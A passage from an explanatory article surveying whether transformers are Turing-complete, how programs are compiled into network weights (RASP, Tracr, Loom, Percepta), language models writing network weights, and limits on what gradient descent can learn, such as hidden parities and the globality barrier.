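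The construction is very slow. A counter holds a whole tape as one number, which the machine can change only in small steps, and a tape of 100 bits can stand for a number around 10³⁰. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the length of the text can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps in the original program. The precision is logarithmic in that length, so it can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The proof also multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length. For arbitrary inputs, it needs extra information about the distance between tokens. Jiang and colleagues show that without this information, their transformers cannot even recognize palindromes.

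Brösamle and Eckstein instead let the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps the program takes. Their transformers use ordinary attention and write a number of tokens proportional to the number of steps. The researchers calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. In earlier constructions, rounding can cause errors in short texts, even with 32-bit precision.

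In 2025 Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that neither the weights nor the precision has to grow. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes how this works. The transformer treats its text as a queue, taking symbols from the front and adding new ones at the back. To add one to 1011, for example, it starts with the digits in reverse order, 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new token depends on the digit four places back and on whether the latest token records a carry. The next four tokens are 0 with a carry, 0 with a carry, 1 and 1, which is 1100 backwards. The required digit is always the same distance back, so no search is needed to find it.

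For a number with eight digits, attention has to read at a distance of eight. So the context window and this distance both have to grow with the memory that the program uses, although the weights stay the same. The construction sets the distance in the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks where tokens are.

Zhou and Lu also constructed transformers that repeat their layers L times before writing each token, carrying out one step of the queue machine each time. This divides both the number of tokens and the length of the window by L, without changing the total computation or stored data. The construction assumes that the model has already stored its input in a suitable form, but it shows that the number of tokens a model writes need not equal the number of steps it takes.

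### One fixed model

In all of these transformer constructions, something grows with the length of the computation, even if only the context window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that the constructions therefore describe families of transformers, much like circuit families with one circuit per input length. They consider such results useful for working out how much precision or context a computation needs, but object to calling them proofs of Turing-completeness. A deployed model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed context window. When the text outgrows the window, other software decides which tokens the model receives next.

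Cui and colleagues call this software the context manager, and they worked out what one fixed transformer can do with different managers. Coding assistants often summarize when the window is full. The model writes a short summary, which replaces the text in the window, and then continues with the rest of the input. Everything the model keeps about the earlier text has to fit into the window, so the system has only a constant amount of memory.

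That rules out some very simple tasks, such as checking whether two long strings in the input are the same. If there are more possible first strings than possible contents of the window, then two different first strings lead to the same contents, and the system gives the same answer for both, even when only one matches the second string. For the same reason, the system cannot check whether one binary number is the sum of two others for numbers of every length.

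Another manager places the window at the front of the text. At each step, it adds the model's new token to the end and deletes the token at the front. The text again works as a queue, but it never gets longer than the original input. Cui and colleagues prove that this system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input, and that a window of two tokens is enough. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues had shown in 2024 that such a queue system becomes Turing-complete if it can add two tokens at a step instead of one, because the queue can then grow.

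A constant amount of memory is enough for some long computations. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. One model with 12 layers wrote a summary of the program's state after about every 512 tokens. The state always fits into a summary because the program needs the same small amount of memory for every Sudoku. The model trained on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens each, and it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take between one and nine million tokens. Without summaries, models with 6 layers often failed on puzzles that take around 16,000 tokens, even after training on puzzles of that length. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

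### How the influence of one token fades

Even if the context window could hold a text of any length, a fixed transformer might not be able to use it. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on how much one token can affect the output.

Attention turns each score s into a weight eˢ and divides it by the total of all the weights. If all scores lie between −2 and 2, no token can have more than e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of another. In a text of a million tokens, a single token then gets a share of at most about 0.0055%. Additional layers allow it some indirect influence through other positions. If a token contributes about 1/j to each position j, then averaging over n positions gives (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, which is roughly (ln n)/n. Each further layer can add another factor of ln n. For a transformer with L layers, changing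 one token before the last changes the output by at most

C · (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where C depends on the network but not on n.

In a long arithmetic expression, changing a single digit usually changes the answer. Suppose the network has to choose each token by some fixed margin over the alternatives. For two sufficiently long expressions that differ in one digit, its outputs are so close that it has to write the same first token for both. The two texts still differ in only one place, so the second token is also the same, as is every later token, including those of the answer. Writing out intermediate steps therefore doesn't help.

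This holds even with unlimited precision. Qiao and colleagues show that a fixed transformer with finite precision fails at arithmetic on arbitrarily long inputs, with or without a margin. They leave open whether transformers with unlimited precision and no margin are Turing-complete, but they prove that random training would find suitable weights with probability zero if the network may use only a limited number of different chains of thought for each input.

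The bound is less informative about real models, because C can be enormous. If scores range from −20 to 20, one token can have about 10¹⁷ times the weight of another, so it can receive almost all the attention even in a text of a million tokens. The proof guarantees only that a token's influence becomes small once the text is long enough.

These results don't contradict the proofs of Turing-completeness, because they make different assumptions.

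| Result | Attention | Precision | What else grows | Turing-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) | Average-hard | Grows | Window | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Ordinary, with growing scores | Grows | Window | Yes |
| Li and Wang | Reads at a set distance | Constant | Window and distance | Yes |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Ordinary | Grows very slowly | Window, depth and width | Yes, up to any chosen limit |
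| Qiao and colleagues | Ordinary, with bounded scores | Constant, or unlimited with a fixed margin | Window | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Any | Constant | Only text outside the window | Depends on the context manager |

The fading happens because the scores are bounded. If a network multiplies its scores by ln n, as in the proof by Jiang and colleagues, a token whose score was ahead by 2 gets n² times the weight of any other. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that is a million times the weight of any other token and more than 1,000 times the weight of all the others combined. Average-hard attention and Li and Wang's attention at a set distance ignore the other tokens completely, so they avoid the fading too. But Li and Wang have to choose a new distance when the program needs more memory, and the theorem by Qiao and colleagues covers only a transformer that stays the same for inputs of every length.

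### Physical computers are finite too

One reply to Cui and colleagues is that no physical computer is Turing-complete in this strict sense. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has a fixed number of states, so some strings are too long for it to compare. The limit for language models can also be very high. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens has 10^5,000,000 possible contents, which is more than the number of strings of 16 million bits. The argument about comparing strings therefore applies only to strings longer than that.

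People still call a laptop's processor universal because adding memory doesn't require a new program, although some details of the hardware do have to change. For example, a processor with 32-bit addresses can reach only 4 gigabytes, and one more bit doubles that. Log precision serves a similar purpose in a transformer by providing enough bits to point to any position in the text. It would be odd to object to this assumption only when it is made about transformers.

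By this standard, the constructions by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and Wang resemble a computer that gets more memory, because the weights stay the same. In the construction by Brösamle and Eckstein, a longer computation can require a deeper network with new weights, which is closer to building a larger circuit. But Cui and colleagues are right that none of these proofs describes a model with a fixed window on its own. The weights in the proofs are also chosen to keep working when the window grows, which is not guaranteed for the weights of a trained model.

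### Memory and tools outside the network

Qiao and colleagues also proved that a fixed transformer becomes Turing-complete as part of an agent, a system in which software calls the model repeatedly and gives it access to memory and tools. In their construction, the memory holds the Turing machine's tape. In each round, one transformer reads the memory and determines whether to stop, another works out the next step, and simple tools fetch the relevant piece of memory and write the result back. A single transformer can do both jobs. The precision the transformers need and the number of tokens they write per call depend only on how many states the Turing machine has, so neither grows with the input. The agent needs about as many rounds as the Turing machine needs steps.

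They compared a similar agent with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The single model could write out its reasoning but had to answer in one response. In the agent, the language model chose the next operation and calculated its result, while the tools only copied numbers in and out of memory. With 30 operations, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. Over all lengths, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy rose from 73% as a single model to 83% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but responses that broke off or used the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agents were sometimes no better or even worse, because every additional call is another chance to make a mistake.

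The experiment is a weak test of the theorem because expressions with 30 operations are short, the models were fairly small, and dividing a calculation into separate calls could help for reasons unrelated to fading influence. The experiment does show that the same network can be noticeably more reliable when other software keeps track of the intermediate results.

It is also harder to tell what the network contributes when a proof is about an agent. Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can run Python, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. The manager could ignore the transformer's output, so even a transformer that always outputs the same token would be enough. A proof that such a system is Turing-complete is therefore not evidence of what the transformer can compute.

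To make the agent by Qiao and colleagues run a different Turing machine, only the transformers' weights have to change, because the tools are the same for every machine. The network therefore holds the program, while the tools provide the memory and the loop. A processor similarly stores very little itself and depends on external memory. With chain of thought, the network does more, because it also has to find the right symbol in its own text, while the surrounding software only appends tokens and runs the network again.

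When a model uses a Python tool, the model writes the program and the interpreter carries out the steps. Chollet listed both programming and sorting among the things that deep learning could not do. A model that writes a sorting program and has a tool run it has done some programming, but the interpreter has done the sorting.

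## Programs written directly into network weights

Most of the networks in these proofs have never been built. Other researchers have written out every weight of similar networks, so anyone can run them and check the answers. These are compiled networks, whose weights come from a known program instead of from training.

### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, 2021) presented RASP, a programming language whose operations match what transformer layers do. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as relu units can. Two others together describe attention. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks those that match, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. Each operation takes up a layer or part of one, so a RASP program becomes a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

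RASP can sort a list in three lines:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
place   = selector_width(smaller)
result  = aggregate(select(place, indices, ==), tokens)
```

The first line marks, for each item, all the items that are smaller. The second counts them, and this count is the item's place in the sorted list, starting from 0. The third moves each item to its place. In the list [3, 1, 2], two items are smaller than 3, none is smaller than 1, and one is smaller than 2. So 1 goes to place 0, 2 to place 1 and 3 to place 2. A fixed-depth sorting circuit uses the same count, and both need the same extra rule for ties.

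In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Suppose the list can contain only 1, 2 and 3. Tracr stores each item as three numbers, one for each value, so 3 becomes (0, 0, 1). The attention weights can then hold a table with a score for every pair of values, for example 100 if the other item is smaller and 0 if it isn't. A score of 100 gives an item e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of an item with a score of 0, so in practice the average covers only the smaller items.

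Attention still cannot count, because it only computes averages. Tracr gets around this with a marker at the start of the list. The marker holds a 1, all the items hold a 0, and every item includes the marker in its average.

| Item | What it averages over | Average | Count of smaller items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Marker, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | Marker | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Marker, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The average is always 1/(count + 1), and a few ReLU units turn it back into the count. A second attention step then fills each output position with the item whose count matches that position, which gives [1, 2, 3].

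Tracr's sorting network needs only two attention steps, so a network doesn't have to be huge or very intricate to sort. The difficulty of learning to sort, which Chollet remarked on, must therefore lie in training. Tracr doesn't contradict that remark, because it involves no learning.

The compiled network is less general than the program it came from. Tracr requires the possible values and the maximum list length in advance, so a network compiled for ten items cannot sort eleven. The three lines of RASP work for any length and can be recompiled unchanged to sort a longer list. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr for people who study the inside of trained networks and want to test their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know.

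### Computers made of layers

A network with a fixed number of layers cannot run a program that needs more steps for some inputs than for others. The usual solution is to run the same layers repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes software that compiles any Turing machine into a neural network. One example machine, with 6 states and 5 symbols, checks whether parentheses match. Its network has 30 units, one for each combination of state and symbol, and each unit is an AND gate. Exactly one unit switches on at each step, and its outgoing weights supply the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Attention then finds the step when the machine last visited the new cell, working out the step number one bit per layer. For a machine that runs for up to 100 steps, this search takes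 seven layers.

A different Turing machine needs different weights in this system. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Angeliki Giannou and colleagues instead built a transformer whose weights act as a processor, while the program is part of the input. The processor has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which is enough to write any program. It subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a given line of the program if the result is zero or negative. To add 3 to 5, for example, a program can subtract 3 from a cell containing 0 to get −3, then subtract −3 from 5.

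According to Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, this design uses ten layers for its one instruction. Turkcan's own design, Loom, fits 22 instructions into eight layers. Loom keeps the program, its data and a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, in a table of 155 by 1,024 numbers. Each forward pass carries out one instruction. If a cell b holds 5 and a cell c holds 3, the instruction "add c to b" goes through the layers like this:

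1. Layer 1 fetches the instruction. Loom writes addresses as bits with the values +1 and −1, and attention compares the program counter with the address of every column in the table. An address that is wrong in a single bit gets about 500 million times less weight than the right one.
2. Layer 2 reads the 5 and the 3, and turns the 3 into −3.
3. Layer 3 looks up values whose address is itself stored in memory, such as item i of a list. In this case it only removes rounding errors.
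4. Layer 4 subtracts: 5 − (−3) = 8.
5. Layer 5 writes the 8 into cell b.
6. Layers 6 and 7 raise the program counter by one. If the instruction were a jump, they would insert the new address instead.
7. Layer 8 rounds all stored bits to exactly +1 or −1, so that small errors don't build up over thousands of steps.

All 22 instructions share the subtraction in layer 4. Loom copies a number by subtracting 0 from it and adds 1 to a number by subtracting −1.

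Layer 4 computes each bit of the result with six relu units, which form three threshold units like the ones that computed parity. For example, the bit worth 4 in 13 − 6 depends only on the last three binary digits of each number. In binary, 13 is 1101 and 6 is 0110, so those digits stand for 5 and 6, and their difference is −1. The bit is 1 if this difference is at least 4 or from −4 to −1, so here it is 1, which matches the correct answer, 7, or 0111 in binary. Turkcan checked the method on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

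A compiler translates programs from a subset of C into Loom's instructions. The same weights run a bubble sort of eight numbers (about 50 instructions), a game of Snake (210) and a simple 3D shooting game (531). A slightly smaller version of the network solves Sudokus with a program of 284 instructions. Loom gave the right result in all 111 of Turkcan's tests. Of its 4.7 million weights, 99.9% are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values.

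Loom sorts by comparing and swapping items one instruction at a time over many passes, the way a person might program it, while the RASP program does all its counting in parallel. Loom can run any small enough program in its supported subset of C, so nobody had to design a network specifically for sorting.

The default version has room for 928 instructions and 64 numbers, each between −128 and 127. It is very slow for a computer. A fast gaming graphics card needs about 10 milliseconds per instruction, and the shooting game needs about 500 instructions per update, so each update takes roughly five seconds. Turkcan suggests that layers like these might one day add strict rules, such as traffic rules, to a network that interprets camera images.

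### Percepta's interpreter

On 11 March 2026, Christos Tzamos and colleagues at the company Percepta published *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, a post about a transformer that runs C programs. The program must first be translated into WebAssembly, an instruction format that web browsers can also run, and the transformer's weights contain an interpreter for these instructions. Turkcan describes the transformer as having 7 layers and 36 numbers per position. It receives the program as text and writes out the execution step by step as more text. Unlike Loom, which overwrites its memory, it keeps adding to this text, so finding a variable's latest value means searching through more and more of it.

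Percepta's main idea was a way to speed up this search. As austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, explains, each attention operation matches on only two numbers, which place the memory addresses on a parabola. An entry for address j can have the coordinates (2j, −j²), for example. To look up address i, the network multiplies these by i and 1 and adds the results:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

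This score is highest when j equals i. If i is 3, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5.

Two numbers are enough to plot each entry as a point. If you stretch a rubber band around all the points, one of the points touching the band always has the highest score, whatever the network is looking for. These points have a fixed order around the band, so software can find the highest-scoring one by repeatedly halving the range. With a million entries, this takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million. The shortcut depends on attention reading only the best match, while attention in ordinary language models averages over many positions and typically matches on 64 or 128 numbers rather than two.

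Percepta claims that its transformer can run millions of steps correctly within seconds. *The Internalization of Computation*, an enthusiastic commentary, repeats the company's figures of 33,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and less than three minutes to solve an extremely hard Sudoku. At 33,000 tokens per second, a million tokens take about 30 seconds.

At least one outsider, the programmer oaustegard, has rebuilt the mechanism, in *llm-as-computer*. Its transformer has compiled weights and uses lookups on a parabola to fetch every instruction and read every value from memory. This rebuild supports the claim that a transformer can work as a computer in this way, which Loom and the earlier proofs also make plausible. The speed and the Sudoku time are still Percepta's own figures.

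Percepta's transformer is a language model only in its design, despite the title of the post. It has never learned any language, so its success doesn't show that a model like ChatGPT could execute programs this reliably.

### Exact arithmetic in an existing language model

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, a preprint from November 2026, Sah tries to combine the two by adding compiled circuits to two already trained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits add, subtract and multiply.

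This is harder than building a network from nothing, because the existing network interferes with the circuit. These models rescale all the numbers at a position before each layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold. If the circuit stores a 7 and the factor is 0.02, the next layer receives 0.14. Sah therefore stores a 1 next to the 7. The model rescales them to 0.14 and 0.02, and their ratio is still 7. The layers have no operation for division, but a sum of many units whose scales increase exponentially approximates it very closely.

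The circuit also needs somewhere to store its results, but the model already uses all the numbers at each position. Sah adds 1,140 new numbers per position to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen, so the model can keep using the original ones for language.

The extended Granite scored 99.17% and the extended Qwen 100% on 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, on a measure that Sah calls ALU-prefix accuracy. Granite also reached 100% when the added circuit used 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Sah also fine-tuned the same models on 12,800 arithmetic examples by training a small set of additional weights, and these versions scored 42.2% and 61.7%. The fine-tuned models never continued a sentence normally after inserting a result, while the models with circuits did so in 98% to 100% of cases.

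The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, which lasted only 400 steps and might have done better with longer training. Sah's compiler builds each circuit for a fixed number of digits, between four and eight, and the circuits do only the arithmetic that Sah designed them for. A model that calls a Python tool gets exact results for numbers of any ordinary size without any change to its weights, but the calculation happens outside the network rather than inside it, as in Sah's models.

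### Language models that write weights

People wrote these compilers and designed the constructions. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model can do this kind of work itself. They gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, the rules of a simplified version of the video game Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to break bricks. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game in a single reply, with no tools for running code, training the network or testing it. The network scored 517 points.

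Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. They also asked Astra for networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. These networks averaged 515 points, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra could not have copied them from a Breakout network in its training data. On two other games, Astra did slightly better than MIT had reported for Asterix and about half as well for Seaquest.

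Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in MIT's Breakout network are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two of these units track the direction of the ball. The other four calculate which column it will come down in, accounting for bounces, and the second layer steers the paddle towards that column. No connection leads to the bricks. Weights of up to 1,000 make the units in the second layer switch fully on or off, whereas half the weights in a trained network for this game are smaller than about 0.08.

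Goworek and colleagues then had two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, independently translate the network back into Python. The models received the weights and the game's rules but were not allowed to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, so the network is a short program in an unusual format.

The MIT report compared Astra's 517 points with 25 for a network of the same design after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The trained network was probably poor, so the gap is weak evidence that Astra's score beats what training can achieve. Goworek and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a better-tuned version of the same training method reached 679 points, although its setup and scoring may have differed.

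Programs in ordinary code also scored higher than networks with hand-written weights. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its network scored about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as high as its own programs. Models have been able to work out a good strategy for a while, and Goworek and colleagues conclude that the new skill is translating it into weights. Their project took three days and most results come from a few attempts, so the exact scores are uncertain.

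### Tasks without a short program

Anyone can state the few rules needed to play this version of Breakout, but people cannot write down precisely how they recognize a handwritten 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, again in one reply, without tools and without seeing any of the images.

| Method | Digits recognized |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
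| Weights written by Astra, average of three attempts | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same design | 96.7% |

The first layer of Astra's networks detects strokes, loops and bars, and the second matches them against several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognized most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. When the researchers asked for a network for digits rotated by 90 degrees, Astra did equally well (49.4%), so it was using its knowledge of what digits look like.

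The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other two methods used 60,000 example images. However, it shows that a written network lacks the information from data that such a task needs. Comparing images with an average works better and isn't more complicated, since it takes only a few lines of code. But it needs the average brightness of 784 pixels for each of ten digits, and those 7,840 numbers have to come from data. The trained network, with about 26,500 weights, is also a fairly small program, but nobody knew how to write it before training produced it.

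For the same reason, it is hard to improve a trained network by hand. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Takehi and colleagues had a model edit 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. The small model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to an analysis that Goworek and colleagues cite, the edit stopped the small model from repeating itself endlessly but did not make it better at maths. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this skill, found that models can write working networks for control tasks from scratch, but are not yet precise enough to repair networks or compress large language models without serious damage elsewhere.

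A compiler can also transfer what one network learned in training to another network. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small network to write children's stories one character at a time, then compiled it into Qwen3.5-0.8B as 40 extra layers. They restricted the story network to whole-number weights and units that are either on or off, so that Qwen could reproduce it exactly with 16-bit numbers. An earlier project, QwenPU, had compiled a processor into a larger Qwen model and run another story network on it as a C program. QwenPU took about 25,000 tokens per character of the story, while LM² takes one. The restrictions made the LM² story network worse at predicting text than the one QwenPU ran, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character instead of 0.894.

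### Written weights against trained ones

The comparison can have the opposite result for tasks that do have a short program. For *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) invented 20 families of puzzle games and never published them. Language models received each game's source code with some levels removed, and had to write the weights of a network that could play those levels. The network had 57,289 weights and ran a block of layers 128 times per move. This repetition is useful for tasks such as tracing a path through a maze.

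With feedback on its first attempts, the best model wrote networks that succeeded in 56% of attempts at the missing levels. Lehmann also trained the same network on the levels the models had been shown, and it succeeded in at most 11%. The trained networks relied on how the games looked. When Lehmann changed the colours and shapes but kept the rules, their success rates fell by 34 to 79 percentage points even on familiar levels, while those of the written networks fell by 1 to 8.

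Python programs were far better than either, however. The four strongest models wrote programs that solved 97% to 100%. When the models could also design the network, their networks solved 68% to 90%, and 93% of the weights were exactly zero. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form", and Goworek and colleagues found much the same for Breakout.

One possible advantage of a neural network over a Python program is that training might improve it further. Lehmann tested this, but the first training step of a standard reinforcement learning method removed most of the written networks' success, as did random changes of the same size. Networks that used the best model's own designs but were trained from random starting weights did no better, and solved only 1%.

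The models had read the rules, while the trained networks had seen only 15 to 30 starting positions per game, so much of the gap between 56% and 11% may come from unequal information. That explanation doesn't fit an older example Lehmann mentions, the Game of Life, because anyone can generate unlimited training examples for it. In this game, cells on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon showed in 2021 that a tiny network can follow these rules exactly, but networks of this size rarely learn to.

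## Whether training finds algorithms that work on longer inputs

Training also tends to fail on some other simple rules besides the Game of Life. Sometimes gradient descent never finds weights that fit the training examples, and sometimes it finds weights that fit them but give wrong answers on longer inputs.

### Parity over a hidden subset

Suppose someone secretly picks some positions in a 30-bit input and labels every input with the parity of its bits at those positions. A learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

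A conventional program can learn the rule easily because each example gives an equation about the hidden subset. For instance, if only bits 1 and 3 of an input are 1 and the label is 1, then exactly one of those two bits is in the subset. A few more than 30 random examples are usually enough to solve for all 30 unknowns by elimination, as with ordinary linear equations.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on this task. Each network had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, enough to represent any of the parities. After the same amount of training, networks with more input bits were less accurate, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing.

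When a network is trained to compute the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits, slightly better weights usually don't lower the loss, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that computes the parity of 14 of the 15 hidden bits is therefore right half the time, the same as random guessing.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also calculated how little the gradient depends on the hidden subset. With labels of +1 and −1, the part of each weight's gradient that depends on the subset is an average of the label times g, where g measures how much the output changes when the weight does. This average is the correlation between g and the hidden parity. There are 2³⁰ possible parities, all uncorrelated with one another, and the squares of g's correlations with them add up to at most the average of g². So for a randomly chosen parity, the expected square is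 at most about a billionth of that average. The gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever bits are in the subset, even with a larger network or a different design.

Parities of small subsets are easier to learn because there are fewer subsets to choose from. There are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits out of 30, but 155 million ways to choose 15. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent with averaged gradients and a little noise can learn random parities efficiently only if the size of the subset stays fixed as the inputs get longer.

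### A network built to learn anything

Abbe and Sandon also proved a result that seems to contradict this. If some algorithm can learn a kind of function from examples in polynomial time, a neural network of polynomial size can learn it too, by gradient descent on one example at a time. Hidden parities are one such kind of function.

The proof relies on initial weights chosen to make the network imitate a conventional learning algorithm such as elimination. Some of the weights serve as the algorithm's memory, and the gradient step after each example updates them as the algorithm would. The initial weights don't depend on the hidden subset, and one network can learn every kind of function that is learnable within a chosen limit on examples and time.

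In Abbe and Sandon's network, the designer supplies the learning algorithm and gradient descent only runs it, whereas ordinary training starts from random weights in a general-purpose design. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to replace a learning algorithm in this way. But their result means that any proof that gradient descent cannot learn some efficiently learnable task must make further assumptions about the network or the training.

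One such assumption is that each step averages over all inputs or a very large batch. A single example gives an exact equation about the hidden bits, but averaging combines many equations into a signal so weak that a tiny amount of noise in the weights hides it. Training then fails on parities from any starting weights.

### The globality barrier

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called the globality degree to predict what ordinary transformers can learn from random starting weights. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together allow predictions slightly better than guessing, given that the learner also knows how often each token occurs. A parity over k hidden bits, with k at most half of all the bits, has a globality degree of k, because someone who knows all but one of the hidden bits still has to guess the answer.

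The main example is a graph of 2n points that form either one cycle or two cycles of n points each. The transformer receives a list of all the connections and has to determine whether two marked points are in the same cycle. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. For GPT-2-style models, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model, with 10 million weights, failed at n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples per step. A graph with n = 7 has only 14 points, and an algorithm that doubles the length of the paths it checks in each round would solve it in three rounds.

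The researchers designed this task to exclude shortcuts. When they instead drew 24 connections among 24 points at random, a transformer was more than 80% accurate after about 2,000 steps. However, it had apparently learned to use clues such as the number of connections at each marked point, rather than to follow a path.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as inputs get longer. They have proved only that training fails on one variant of the cycle task, under assumptions that include averaging gradients over all inputs.

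### Training on intermediate steps

The globality falls if the training examples include the steps of a solution. For example, if the hidden bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the model can learn to write their running parity, 1, 1, 0, 1. Each value depends only on the previous value and one more input bit, so the globality is 2. Training can then find the relevant bits one at a time instead of all at once. The cycle task also becomes easy to learn if the examples follow the path from one of the marked points.

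Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed a similar effect in 2017. They gave a network several small images, each showing one line, and trained it to tell whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. A network that learned only from the final answers made no progress once each input contained enough images. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a label learned much faster.

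In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach extended this idea to every function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently. Even a linear model, with no hidden layers, can learn to compute any such function token by token from a suitable set of worked examples. The model can compute nonlinear functions because choosing a definite token after each step is a nonlinear operation. Malach also showed that using fewer steps can make each step harder to learn. For example, finding the parity of 16 bits takes 15 steps if each step combines two values, but only 5 if each combines four. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity in a single gradient step if training supplies the correct intermediate parities.

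But someone has to supply those steps, and writing the running parity of a hidden subset requires already knowing the subset. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to show that training also fails for transformers that may write extra tokens but get no examples of what to write. So in experiments that supply the steps, much of the algorithm comes from whoever prepares the examples.

Learning to write correct steps also doesn't guarantee that a model can solve problems that need more steps. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to follow paths of 6 connections in graphs of 24 points. It soon did this perfectly, but it failed on paths of 12 connections in graphs of the same size. They then let the model see only the question and the latest step. This forced it to learn a rule for getting from any step to the next, which let it follow the longer paths.

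The same method extended parity from 30 bits in training to between 50 and 55 in testing. It extended addition from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural input format that includes random tokens.

### Networks with a separate memory

Before transformers, researchers tried to make algorithms easier to learn by giving networks a separate memory. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind presented the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads from and writes to a table of numbers. It chooses locations by attention, so every read is a weighted average, which lets gradient descent train the whole system.

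Trained to copy sequences of up to 20 items, the Neural Turing Machine could also copy 50 items with very few mistakes. At 120 items, it repeated one item, which shifted everything after it by one place. It also learned to sort the 16 highest-priority items out of 20, a small version of the sorting that Chollet called tremendously difficult three years later.

Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever's Neural GPU, from 2015, applies the same small layers repeatedly to a grid of numbers, with more repetitions for longer inputs. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, their best networks added and multiplied numbers of 2,000 bits without error. The result was difficult to reproduce. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), success depended heavily on the random starting weights, and training required several special techniques, such as starting with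 short problems and adding noise to the gradients.

The networks that succeeded had not always learned multiplication exactly. In 2016 Eric Price, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever described a Neural GPU that was nearly perfect on random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits. It could still fail at 2 × 2 if both numbers had many leading zeros. Random test numbers almost never have many leading zeros, so the network scored well despite the error.

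### Tests ordered by the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need only a fixed amount of memory. Context-free languages need a stack, where the machine can reach only the most recent item. Context-sensitive languages need a tape about as long as the input.

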